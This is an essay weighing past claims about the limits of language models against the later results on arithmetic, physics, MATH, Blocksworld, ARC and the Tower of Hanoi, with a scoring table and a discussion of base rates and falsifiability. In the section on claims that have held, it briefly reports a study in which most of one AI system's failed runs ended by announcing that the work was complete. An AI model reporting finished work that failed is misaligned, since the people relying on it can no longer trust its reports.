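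To someone climbing the tree, progress looks much like the record of language models. Each branch is a little different from the last, some looked out of reach until the climber got to them, and every metre gained does bring the moon closer. The first nine metres of a ten-metre tree can also be just like the first nine metres of a thirty-metre one. A companion might correctly warn that the tree was about to end and still be unable to explain how the next branch differed from all the earlier ones. Because a real limit can look like every earlier step until someone reaches it, a person who insists on the commenter's standard will sometimes reject a true warning.

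The record of progress is still useful evidence, because it rules out a plateau at any level already passed. It can make a plateau within a given period less likely without making one less likely in the next year. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that a plateau begins within ten years, spread evenly at 5% a year. After six years without one, 70% of the original probability remains, including 20 percentage points for a plateau in the last four years. The chance of a plateau within the ten years has fallen from 50% to about 29% (20/70), but the chance that one begins in the next year has risen from 5% to about 7% (5/70).

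Dreyfus's comparison of AI research to climbing a tree to reach the moon shows that steady progress is compatible with a limit, but it gives no reason to think that AI research faces one. In the case of trees, we have independent evidence of a limit. The tallest known tree is about 116 metres high, and botanists think that the difficulty of lifting water keeps trees from growing much taller. Anyone who knows this can predict roughly where the climb will end without having seen the top. A sceptic about language models likewise needs to identify a cause that limits what training can produce and give evidence that it is present.

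### What each side has to show

Lunt's critic put the burden of proof on whoever predicts a break in the trend. Lunt, writing as talelore, rejected this because he has little confidence in extrapolating from past progress. He thinks breakthroughs are discontinuous, and he prefers to examine the nature of the problem directly. He is right in principle that direct knowledge of a cause is a better basis for prediction than a trend line. But that knowledge has to be reliable, and his came largely from his impression of where models failed in his own work.

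Others who dismissed the trend have had to reconsider. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, a combative post about METR's time horizons, attacked forecasters for relying on straight lines on graphs because they had little else to go on. In 2026 its author added a note near the top saying "It looks like I was wrong!" One retraction can't show that extrapolation is a sound method, but it is a reminder that dismissing a trend is also a forecast and can be wrong.

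People who extend a trend also need to show that it applies to the tasks they care about. The Elo rating of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, rose very quickly in the mid-2010s, but nobody could have used that rise to predict when AGI would arrive. METR's tasks are much broader than Go, but METR (2026) pointed out that all the tasks in one of its task sets are self-contained, while most months-long work that people do requires collaboration. It also asked whether an AI with a three-year time horizon could replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or could do the whole job independently. It concluded that there is no right answer, because none of its tasks involve repeated interaction with a person. A forecaster who extends the line to three years and concludes that AI will then do three-year jobs is making an assumption that the data can't support.

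The choice of tasks may also bias the trend upwards. A later contributor to the discussion of short timelines argued that developers work hardest on whatever they can measure, and that anything they can measure becomes a benchmark. They get the least feedback on the remaining abilities, so progress on those is probably slower than progress on benchmarks. It is hard to know how much slower, because those abilities are hard to measure.

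What each side has to show therefore depends on how far the forecast goes beyond what anyone has measured. The trend is good evidence that next year's models will complete somewhat longer software tasks than this year's, and a sceptic needs a specific reason to expect its causes to stop working. If the forecast is about whether models will run a laboratory for three years, the optimist has to argue that this needs more of what is already improving. The sceptic has to argue that it needs something else, that developers won't supply it in time, and that the job can't be done without it. If neither side can make its case, the weakness of one argument isn't evidence for the other side's forecast.

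## How earlier claims about limits turned out

People have made claims about the limits of language models since before GPT-3, so we can check how often they were right. Some claims have held, some have failed, and others were too vague to score. Several of those that failed were about a training recipe that developers had changed by the time models succeeded. This record is more mixed than Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) suggest in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, where they conclude that models have so far passed every predicted plateau.

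The ten claims in this section meet four conditions. Each was made publicly between 2020 and March 2025, so there have been at least eighteen months for it to be proved wrong. Each was about what language models in general could do, not just one model's score. Each came with a reason. People also still cite all ten claims, which makes this a sample of famous claims that may not be typical.

### Simple sums and pushed tables

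In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text can't learn what the text means, because meaning connects words to something outside them. As an illustration, they had GPT-2 complete the sentence "Three plus five equals" five times. Four completions gave seven, six, ten and five, and one gave no number. They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any model trained on text alone.

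OpenAI had already published a counterexample when the paper was presented that July. In May, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reported that GPT-3 correctly answered 100% of two-digit additions and 80.2% of three-digit ones after seeing a few worked examples. GPT-3 was mainly a larger GPT-2. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) tested four later models that had been pretrained but not trained further to be assistants, and they scored between 98.5% and 100% on simple additions.

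Scale alone was not enough for longer sums. *Limitations of Language Models in Arithmetic and Symbolic Induction* (2022) trained models on sums of up to five digits. One model got nearly all sums of those lengths right but none of the longer ones. A method in which a "tutor" demonstrated each step kept accuracy at 100% up to 30 digits. Bender and Koller's example failed, but none of this refutes their thesis about meaning, since a right answer doesn't show whether a model knows what "three" refers to.

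LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made a similar claim about physics in a January 2022 interview. His example was that an object on a table moves when you push the table. He believed that no text explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it.

Models soon answered such questions. *Causal Parrots* (2023) asked GPT-3 and GPT-4 where a ball ends up if someone places it on a tilted board above a bucket, and both said in the bucket. The paper argues that models repeat causal facts found in their training text, and that such answers don't show causal understanding. If so, LeCun's reason was wrong, because the text did contain the facts. West's *Advances in apparent conceptual physics reasoning in GPT-4* (2023) found that GPT-4 came close to expert level on the Force Concept Inventory, a standard test of Newtonian mechanics. The previous model had shown minimal understanding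 on the same test. The test dates from 1992, so GPT-4 may have seen its questions in training.

Recognising when a video breaks the laws of physics is a different ability. *Pixels to Principles* (2025) showed several models a clip of a ball rolling up a ramp without slowing down, and even the largest versions described things that weren't there. LeCun's broader view, that text is a poor source of knowledge about the physical world, could still be right. But his example was about what a model could learn from text, and that claim turned out to be wrong within about a year.

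### Mathematics, planning and puzzles

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, in 2021. *Language Model Behavior* (2023) notes that models got less than 10% of such problems right even after training on similar ones. Hendrycks and colleagues calculated that, if scores kept rising with model size at the same rate, a model would need about 10^35 parameters to reach 40%. They concluded that progress would probably require new algorithms. About a year later, Google's Minerva reached 50% with 540 billion parameters. Google had trained it further on mathematical text, let it write out its working, and taken its most common answer from many attempts at each problem. In 2024 OpenAI's o1, trained with reinforcement learning, solved about 95% of a 500-problem sample from MATH.

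The forecast was therefore badly wrong about scores but partly right about the cause. Minerva used the same kind of network and the same next-token training, but better data and more computation at inference produced gains that would have taken impractically long to reach by increasing size alone.

Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues argued from 2022 on that language models can't plan. In their best-known test, Blocksworld, the model has to list the moves that turn one arrangement of blocks into another. They suspected that models were retrieving familiar solutions, so they also reworded the problems while keeping the logic the same. GPT-4 solved about a third of the ordinary problems and almost none of the reworded ones.

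The disguise made recall less useful, but it also made the problems strange. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* points out that in one version an object could "feast" another object, and that the version with random strings would be nearly incomprehensible to people too. A reader of the same post found a plainer fault in another planning test, where a scheduling problem gave no travel time for a journey its official solution required.

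When Valmeekam and colleagues tested o1-preview, an early version of o1, in 2024, it solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. It solved only 24% of problems that needed at least 20 moves. The best model without reasoning training had solved 63% of the ordinary problems but less than 5% of the disguised ones, so scale was improving results on ordinary problems but hardly on disguised ones. Late in 2025, Augusto Corrêa and colleagues found that GPT-5 solved about as many standard planning tasks as LAMA, a conventional planning program. Disguising the tasks still lowered performance, but less than earlier studies had found.

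In each of Chollet's ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must find the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second. In June 2024 Chollet said that models did badly because each puzzle was unfamiliar, and that approaches driven by scaling had plateaued. He expected progress to require combining neural networks with a search through possible programs. The best score on the hidden puzzles at the time was 34%, by a team that had trained a model on millions of artificial puzzles and kept training it during the test. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about 5% without such training.

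*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, written that month, gave a 10% chance that language models on their own would reach 85% on ARC before hybrid systems did. In December OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within the cost limit and 87.5% with far more computation. OpenAI had trained o3 on some of the public ARC puzzles. Carlini thought the result partly refuted the idea that models can't generalise from a few examples, but noted how expensive it was. By 2026 ARC Prize had verified a score of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about half a dollar a puzzle.

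ARC Prize released the harder ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025 and argued that scaling up existing methods would not be enough to beat it. O3 scored about 3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 77% in February 2026. Reasoning models already existed when ARC Prize made this claim, and companies have published too little to show whether later ones succeeded through a new method or more of the old one. The table below gives the claim the benefit of the doubt and counts it as overtaken after a change of recipe. (ARC-AGI-3 tests something else, learning during play.)

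### Claims that have held

In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues described the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often can't answer questions that start from B. Larger models did no better in their experiments. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent it could name the celebrity only 33%. The proposed reason is that next-token training on "A is B" makes the model better at predicting B from A, but not A from B.

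Developers can work around this. A model that has both facts in its prompt can usually reverse them, and in 2024 researchers at Meta largely removed the problem by also training on reversed text. Both remedies change the model's input, so the claim about ordinary one-directional training still holds. The limit has mattered less than many people expected because an important fact usually appears in both directions somewhere in the training text.

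Marcus's "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" appeared in March 2022. Its title is hard to judge as a prediction, but Marcus has since said his main claim was that scaling alone would not solve reasoning or invented facts. The part about invented facts has held. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a 2026 study in which human reviewers found fabricated or unsupported claims in AI-written papers that had passed automated review. In another study, three quarters of one system's failed runs still ended with a message that the work was complete. Both studies used models older than GPT-6 Astra, and invented facts may well have become rarer, but nobody has solved the problem, by scaling or otherwise.

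### Claims that nobody can score

In 2020 the philosopher Luciano Floridi and Massimo Chiriatti, a technologist at IBM Italia, reported that GPT-3 had failed tests of mathematics, semantics and ethics. They concluded that seeing it as the beginning of general AI was "uninformed science fiction". *Imitating Imitation*, a reply, objects that the mathematics test targeted a known weakness in calculation. Even if the tests had been perfect, no later score could settle whether their conclusion was right. People still disagree about whether GPT-6 Astra, a descendant of GPT-3, is a step towards general intelligence.

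Marcus's early criticism has the same difficulty. In 2020 he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published examples in which GPT-3 misunderstood everyday situations. In one prompt, a very thirsty person had absentmindedly put a teaspoon of grape juice in their cranberry juice. GPT-3 had the person drink it, then added "You are now dead." In *Gaslighting and reality in AI*, Marcus writes that the underlying problem was the lack of a robust model of how events unfold, and that he stands by this. LeCun had told him in 2019 that his objections were only about mathematics.

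In *My Bet*, written in 2022, Scott Alexander gave a newer version of GPT-3 six of the prompts that the original had failed. He scored it 4.5 out of 6. He also tried similar prompts of his own to check that OpenAI hadn't just added Marcus's examples to the training data.

In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, Davis and Marcus (2022) replied by rerunning the whole set, and found that the success rate had risen only from 45% to 50%. They pointed out that retesting only the failures can reveal improvement but not deterioration. For example, when asked how many frogs are on a log if it starts with six, two leave and three join, the original GPT-3 gave the correct answer, seven, but the newer version answered five.

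The objection is strong because models' answers vary from one attempt to the next. If every prompt had a 45% chance of success each time, a model that had not improved would still correctly answer at least four of six prompts it had failed before about a quarter of the time. The real odds were probably lower, since a prompt that a model has failed once is likely to be harder than average.

Alexander's broader expectation held up better than his test. *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reports that the next major model solved 15 problems that GPT-3 had failed. He had also conceded that such fixes don't prove Marcus wrong. A critic could still truthfully say that ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, had no real intelligence even if somebody repaired its most obvious faults. But for the same reason, those faults would have been poor evidence for that claim.

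### The ten claims side by side

| Claim | Reason given | Early result | Latest result | What closed the gap | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bender and Koller, 2020: no pure language model can add three and five | Text doesn't teach meaning | GPT-2 wrong five times out of five | 98.5–100% on simple sums (2025) | Scale | Overtaken, same recipe |
| LeCun, 2022: text can't teach everyday physics | Nobody writes it down | No score | Near expert level on a written test (2023) | Mostly scale | Overtaken, same recipe |
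| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021: size alone won't solve competition mathematics | Scores rise too slowly with size | Under 10% | About 95% (2024); 98% on the harder FrontierMath Tier 4 (2026) | Targeted data, chain of thought, reinforcement learning | Overtaken, changed recipe |
| Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2022: models can't plan | They retrieve familiar solutions | A third solved; almost none when disguised | 98%, or 53% when disguised (2024); GPT-5 level with a conventional planner (2025) | Reinforcement learning | Overtaken, changed recipe |
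| Chollet, 2024: scaling won't solve ARC-AGI-1 | The puzzles are unfamiliar | 5% | 98% (2026) | Reinforcement learning, long reasoning, targeted data | Overtaken, changed recipe |
| ARC Prize, 2025: scaling won't solve ARC-AGI-2 | Existing methods adapt too poorly | 3% | 77% (2026) | Unclear | Overtaken, probably changed recipe |
| Berglund and colleagues, 2023: models don't learn facts in reverse | Training strengthens one direction | 33%, against 79% forwards | Largely removed by reversed training text (2024) | Targeted data, as a workaround | Still standing |
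| Marcus, 2022: scale won't end invented facts | Matching patterns doesn't ensure truth | No score | Fabrications in AI-written papers (2026) | Nothing yet | Still standing |
| Marcus, 2020: models lack a robust picture of events | They learn surface patterns | 45% | 50% (2022); 15 old failures solved (2023) | Mostly scale, for the examples | Too vague |
| Floridi and Chiriatti, 2020: GPT-3 is no start towards general AI | It failed three tests | Three failures | No agreed test | Not applicable | Too vague |

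### Did reasoning models vindicate the sceptics?

Four of the claims failed only after developers had changed, or probably changed, the training recipe. Sceptics can reasonably count these as successes, because they had said that larger pretrained models wouldn't be enough, and companies did turn to other methods. Carlini noted in March 2025 that GPT-4.5, a much more expensive model, was only slightly better than GPT-4 on nearly every benchmark. Larger models had made almost no progress on disguised Blocksworld before o1-preview.

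Some sceptics had also said roughly what language models lacked. Chollet wanted systems that search and adapt while they work, and he suspected that o3 was in effect searching through chains of thought. Kambhampati had recommended pairing a language model with a separate program that checks its plans. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers also uses a checker, but during training.

The sceptics' critics reply that the forecast was about the field. Few people cared whether GPT-4's exact recipe would keep working. They wanted to know whether AI would soon be able to plan or solve unfamiliar puzzles, and anyone who believed the sceptics would have been surprised within a few years at most. The new systems also differed less from earlier models than some sceptics had called for. OpenAI built o1 and o3 by adding a stage of training, and they are still neural networks that produce text token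 by token. In 2022 Marcus had recommended combining neural networks with programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. He has since argued that models that write and run code do this. That is true of those models, but it doesn't explain o1-preview's results on Blocksworld, because o1-preview had no code tools.

A sceptic also can't use reasoning models both as a vindication and as further proof of the old limit. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, Marcus's 2025 article in Communications of the ACM, cited a disputed Apple study to argue that reasoning models still failed at classic problems outside their training distribution. A later success by these models at such problems counts against the claim that they have the old limit, and if they have removed it, it was never a limit on the field as a whole.

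So the sceptics were mostly right about pretraining but mostly wrong about what AI systems would be able to do a few years later. The second question matters more for a forecast like Aschenbrenner's, but timing matters too. The MATH forecast lasted about a year and Chollet's claim about ARC-AGI-1 lasted six months, but it took about two years for any model to solve even half of the disguised Blocksworld problems, and a delay that long would be enough to ruin a forecast for 2027.

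The decisive results on Blocksworld and ARC-AGI-1 both came in the last four months of 2024, from the same company and the same new kind of training, which also brought scores on MATH close to the maximum. The four cases are therefore not independent. They show that one change in training can remove more than one apparent limit at once, but they are much weaker evidence that another such change will arrive whenever the field needs one.

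### Laudan's pessimistic induction

The argument that most past claims about AI's limits failed, so current ones probably will too, resembles an inference that philosophers of science have debated for decades. In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981), Larry Laudan listed once-successful theories that scientists now reject, such as the phlogiston theory of burning and the theory that light travels through an ether. He suggested that for every successful past theory whose central terms refer to real things, one could find half a dozen whose terms don't. If so, success is a poor guide to truth, and scientists may well come to reject today's successful theories too.

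Marc Lange found a flaw in this kind of counting, which he called the turnover fallacy. If scientists find a lasting theory in each of nine subjects but replace their theory in a tenth subject ten times, ten of the 20 theories they have held are false, even though at least nine of the ten current theories are true at any moment. Claims about language models could follow the same pattern. A critic who names a new limit after every model adds a refuted claim each time, while someone who said once in 2022 that models would keep inventing facts adds only one correct claim.

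Another objection to Laudan is that parts of a rejected theory often survive in its successor. The claim that language models can't plan failed, but the idea that size alone wouldn't make them plan well survived. Anyone who counts whole claims as simply true or false will miss the parts that survive.

The theories Laudan cited had made many correct predictions before they failed, which is why their failure was disturbing. Most claims about what language models can't do had no such successes. They explained failures that people had already seen. Their poor record is little evidence against a claim that rests on a well-tested theory of what training can produce, if anyone develops one.

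Optimistic forecasts about AI have also failed. Carlini recalls that in the 1970s Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. Later enthusiasts for expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules, were also mostly disappointed. Someone who rejects today's claims about limits because earlier ones were wrong should be equally suspicious of forecasts that AGI is near.

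### What a base rate can tell a forecaster

Of the ten claims, eight are clear enough to score. Models have overtaken six of those eight (75%), but only two (25%) while developers kept roughly the same recipe. Counting the two vague claims as not overtaken lowers these figures to 60% and 20%. If the two claims that reasoning models overtook in late 2024 count as one event, the 75% becomes 71% (five of seven). The base rate is therefore between 20% and 75%, depending mainly on whether a claim overtaken after a change of recipe counts.

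The 75% would be very uncertain even if these claims were a random sample, since a standard 95% interval for eight cases runs from about 41% to 93%. They aren't a random sample, because refuted claims make better stories. Carlini describes how until about 2021 he was sure that next-token prediction couldn't produce coherent text longer than a few paragraphs, but people rarely write essays about doubts that have held up so far.

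Vague claims distort the count in the other direction, because they can't be shown wrong and so are never counted as failures. Carlini asks anyone who believes in a fundamental limit to name in advance a specific result that would change their mind. If more people had done this in 2020, two rows of the table would have clearer outcomes.

Which tests people repeat also matters, because researchers are more likely to rerun a test when a new model might do well on it. Gusev and Bernal Neira found large gains on the tests that someone had rerun on later models. On CORE-Bench, which asks models to reproduce published computational results, the best score on the hardest tasks rose from 21% in 2024 to 78% with a model from late 2025. But in early 2025 the best agent scored 27% at replicating machine-learning papers, against 41% for people on the same subset. They found no later result for that test,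 so it is unclear whether the score has risen since.

Developers also work on failures that embarrass them. Once an example becomes famous, people discuss the right answer online, and their discussions become training text. A company can also deliberately collect similar problems, as OpenAI did with ARC. Models' later success on famous examples is real, but they overcome unpublicised failures more slowly than that success suggests.

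Most of these biases make limits look weaker than they are, so 75% is probably too high a failure rate for claimed limits in general, although the recent claims that still stand have had less time to fail. A forecaster who knows only that a serious critic has proposed a limit should start with a chance below 75% that something developers build in the next few years will overcome it. For current methods with more computing power, the starting figure should be nearer 25%.

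## What makes a difference principled

A base rate is only a starting point, and anyone who examines the claim itself can do better. The aim is to tell whether the proposed difference is superficial, meaning that it separates the failed tasks from the mastered ones but says nothing about tasks or models that nobody has tested yet. A principled difference has a definition that doesn't depend on the results, comes with a cause, and correctly predicts new successes and failures. Six criteria help to tell them apart:

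1. People who haven't seen the results sort tasks by the feature in the same way.
2. The feature survives a backtest, meaning that in earlier years it would not have forbidden gains that then happened.
3. A cause links the feature to something that training does or leaves out.
4. The ability in question stayed flat while other abilities rose.
5. Experiments have excluded rival explanations of the failures.
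6. The claim forbids some result by a stated date.

A proposed difference counts as principled only if it has a blind definition, a clean backtest, a cause and a dated prediction. Flat progress and ruling out rival explanations strengthen the case but aren't required. A real limit may not have slowed progress yet, just as a person climbing a tree can rise steadily until they reach the top, and no experiment can rule out every rival explanation.

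### Definitions, backtests and repairs

A feature isn't projectible if sceptics move its boundary after each new success, as some do with "real creativity". The length of a puzzle's shortest solution doesn't have this problem. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third, one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, a number anyone can work out without running a model. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) uses features of this kind to explain which puzzles small models can learn: how quickly the shortest solution lengthens as the puzzle grows, how many moves are available, and how local each move's effects are.

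Lunt's "deep thinking" is a worse criterion. On his account, a Math Olympiad problem requires deep thinking only from someone who hasn't seen millions of similar problems, so people would need to know what was in the training data to classify it.

A sceptic can measure how well people agree. Suppose two people independently sort 40 new tasks into those that need original ideas and those that don't. Each puts half the tasks in each group, and they agree on 30. They would agree on about 20 by chance. A standard correction, Cohen's kappa, divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

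(0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.5

This agreement is only halfway between chance and perfect. If models later succeeded at the ten disputed tasks, the sceptic could say those tasks had never needed original ideas.

A backtest checks whether a feature would have led to wrong predictions about past models. "Needs a plan of several steps" fails, because in 2022 it would have ruled out the results o1-preview later achieved on Blocksworld. "Needs news from after the end of the training data" passes. Since GPT-3, models without a search tool or the news in their prompt have been unable to report the result of a match played a week after their training data ended. A search tool supplies the news, so even a principled difference needn't lead to a plateau. Passing a backtest adds little support for a feature invented today, because its inventor already knows which gains it has to allow for.

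A sceptic whose claim fails can also revise it. Karl Popper, the philosopher who held that scientific theories must be refutable, accepted a revision only if it didn't make the theory harder to refute. In 1970 his former colleague Imre Lakatos proposed judging a series of versions together. He called a research programme progressive if its new versions predict new facts and some of those predictions come true, and degenerating if each version only explains results that were already known.

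When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's theory and proposed an unseen planet. In 1846 observers found Neptune within a degree of where he had calculated. He later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever found it. Both repairs were legitimate because astronomers could check them by looking for the planets. Saying after the failed searches that Vulcan must be invisible would have been ad hoc. Popper objected to repairs like that, which only protect a theory.

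The suspicion that language models retrieve familiar plans was, by this standard, a good repair to the claim that they can't plan. GPT-4 could solve some Blocksworld problems, which counted against that claim. But if it was retrieving familiar plans, it should have failed when the problems were disguised, and it did. When o1-preview later solved half of the disguised problems, a sceptic could have replied that it was only imitating planning. That repair would have been degenerating unless the sceptic also named a task at which an imitator would fail.

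### Causes and flat lines

If we don't know why a feature of a task is linked to failure, the feature may still predict how the next model will do, but we can't tell whether it will keep doing so after developers change the training. The reversal curse has a well-supported cause, training on facts stated in only one direction, and knowing this suggested the remedy that worked.

LeCun also proposed a cause, that no text explains everyday physics, but it turned out to be wrong, so even a plausible cause needs evidence of its own. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) warn against assuming that a mechanism that is enough for a task is also required for it. Researchers had suggested that some visual reasoning tasks need feedback mechanisms, but Funke and colleagues' own experiments indicated that networks might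 manage without them.

Flat progress on a task is evidence that whatever improves models in general isn't improving the ability the task requires. (The next section covers how to tell whether a score is really flat.) Disguised Blocksworld met this criterion before September 2024, since larger models were improving mainly on the plain problems. Its scores really were flat, but they rose with the next training recipe. Everyday physics doesn't meet the criterion, because scores on it jumped in a single generation of models.

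### What a failure says about ability

A model can fail a test for reasons that have little to do with the ability the test is meant to measure. To deal with this, Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrowed a distinction from linguistics between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested. Babies, for example, know that unsupported things fall. When psychologists put on a puppet show for them, they look longer at an object that floats in mid-air than at one that rests on a surface. They still drop their toys, perhaps only because they can't control their hands well.

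Removing an obstacle can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees that grow up around people don't learn to speak English, but that might just be because they have the wrong vocal tract. So researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which makes it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

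Researchers can use the same procedure on models by identifying a possible obstacle, removing it and testing again. Such obstacles are common, and *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites work by Hu and Frank showing that a task's side demands can hide what a model can do. But optimists can abuse the distinction too. Blaming every failure on the prompt or the format is as ad hoc as claiming that the planet Vulcan exists but is invisible, unless changing the prompt or format restores performance.

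### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025 a paper from Apple started an argument about this. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested how reasoning models cope as problems get harder. Models may have seen the answers to the usual mathematics tests in training, so the researchers used four puzzles whose size they could increase without changing the rules. These were the Tower of Hanoi, a checkers puzzle, a version of Blocksworld, and River Crossing, in which actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. A program checked every move.

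"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, compared DeepSeek's R1 with its predecessor V3, and also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Claude and the DeepSeek models could use up to 64,000 tokens, and each model had 25 attempts at each size of puzzle.

On the smallest puzzles, the standard models did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models were ahead on medium-sized puzzles. On larger ones, the accuracy of both kinds dropped to almost zero, at around eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi. Near that point the reasoning models began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt, so that a model only had to carry out the steps, made hardly any difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches may be facing fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

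In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) blamed the tests for the models' failures. (By his account, Claude Opus did most of the writing.) His strongest objection was that six or more pairs can't cross the river in a boat for three, so the models had scored zero on puzzles with no solution. He also argued that the longest Hanoi solutions were too long to fit in an answer. At ten tokens a move, 12 disks take about 41,000 tokens and 13 take about 82,000. In one replication, a model gave the pattern and then wrote that it was stopping to keep the answer short. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models did very well, though he ran only a few trials.

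Shojaee and colleagues revised the paper, dropping River Crossing with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi with more than 12 disks, but they kept their conclusion. Models were already failing at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. The Tower of Hanoi with eight disks takes 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens, and models usually made their first wrong move at around move 40. Lawsen had conceded that the collapse came well before the token limit and suggested that models were cutting their answers short, but that can't explain a wrong move near the beginning.

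The 15-disk program doesn't settle the matter either, because programs for the Tower of Hanoi are easy to find online and a model might write one from memory without being able to carry out its steps. Shojaee and colleagues didn't allow tools because they wanted to measure the model's own reasoning. That is a reasonable aim, but anyone making forecasts about AI systems has to count a model that writes and runs the program as having solved the puzzle.

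Occasional slips adding up, as they did in the 100-step proofs, could also explain R1's collapse at nine disks. R1 solved 18.2% of its eight-disk puzzles, which take 255 moves. If it was equally likely to go wrong at every move, its error rate was about 0.7% per move (0.9933^255 is about 0.18). Nine disks take 511 moves, so at the same error rate it would succeed about 3% of the time and fail 25 attempts in a row more than 40% of the time. The collapse is therefore about what we should expect if R1 was no worse at each move than before.

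Shojaee and colleagues tested whether random sampling caused R1's failures by having it always choose the most probable token. It still collapsed, at eight disks. But the most probable token can also be wrong, so the test rules out unlucky sampling but not slips in general. A constant error rate doesn't fully explain the results, though. Claude made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but made an error before move 50 with 12, and slips that rare wouldn't make an 11-move River Crossing so hard.

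*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated two of the tests with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten times for each puzzle. The model was asked for only a fixed number of Hanoi moves at a time, which kept each answer short, but it still failed consistently from about eight disks. This is evidence against the output limit as the explanation. Accumulated slips could still explain the failures, because the model had to get every move right. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse. They mostly made legal moves but kept returning to earlier positions.

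Length alone was evidently a poor measure of difficulty in solvable River Crossing puzzles. Gemini got 100 pairs across in a boat that holds four. This takes 197 crossings but is easy, because two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back, again and again. Gemini had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat that holds three, where very few sequences of moves work.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) dealt with the slips directly. Its scaffold gave each move of a 20-disk puzzle to a separate agent, discarded answers that showed signs of trouble, and kept collecting votes until one answer led by a margin of k. The system made over a million moves without a mistake. Voting is powerful if errors are independent. Suppose each vote is right 99% of the time and all the wrong votes agree with each other. The wrong answer then wins with probability

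1 / (1 + 99^k)

This is about one in a million for k = 3 and about one in 96 million for k = 4. The paper still calls the reliability of single models fundamentally limited, but a scaffold was enough to get past that limit on this puzzle.

Newer models show similar drops. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine kinds of puzzle. Accuracy often fell by more than 50% past a certain size, and longer reasoning didn't reliably help. Utsho and colleagues argue that genuine reasoning would get worse gradually, so an abrupt drop points to brittle shortcuts. But a constant error rate per move also produces an abrupt drop. At 99% accuracy per move, a model solves a five-disk Tower of Hanoi 73% of the time, an eight-disk one 8% of the time, and a ten-disk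 one about once in 29,000 attempts. Researchers need to measure errors per move as the puzzles grow to tell these explanations apart.

Marcus, who welcomed the Apple paper in Communications of the ACM, conceded that many people also fail with eight disks, but replied that they often fail for lack of memory, which shouldn't limit a computer. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the word "anthropofabulation" for judging machines against an inflated idea of human competence. Mirzadeh told Marcus that the Apple paper had never claimed people have no limits, and that its point was the models' failure to follow an algorithm they had been given. That failure is the most interesting result, but occasional slips would produce it too. The puzzles are therefore good evidence that the reasoning models of 2025 carried out long procedures unreliably, but much weaker evidence of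 a barrier that later training or a better scaffold couldn't remove.

### Sotala's list and fresh tasks

Popper objected to theories that could explain whatever happened, because they ruled nothing out. "Language models will plateau" has this flaw unless it comes with a date, because a sceptic can always postpone the plateau by a few years. "Language models will never run a company" needs no date, since one success would refute it.

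In April 2025 the writer Kaj Sotala published *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, which lists simple tasks that models got wrong. One was a sliding puzzle with six pieces on a three-by-three board. Pieces vanished and reappeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's solution, and GPT-4.5 gave 30 moves as the minimum when the right answer was 15. In a story Sotala was writing with Claude, a character left an item in her jacket, put the jacket in a closet, and later touched the item in her pocket. He argued that models were applying stereotyped patterns instead of looking at the actual problem, and would therefore fail at anything really new. He added that he would not change his mind at all if later models succeeded at every task on the list.

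That can be reasonable, even though it sounds like a refusal to be proved wrong. Developers can train on the tasks once the list is public, and Sotala was certain that this would fix the failures. He claimed that models don't generalise to such simple tasks without the extra training. If later models have a 95% chance of passing the list when his claim is true and a 98% chance when it is false, their passing has a likelihood ratio of 0.97, so hardly anyone should change their mind.

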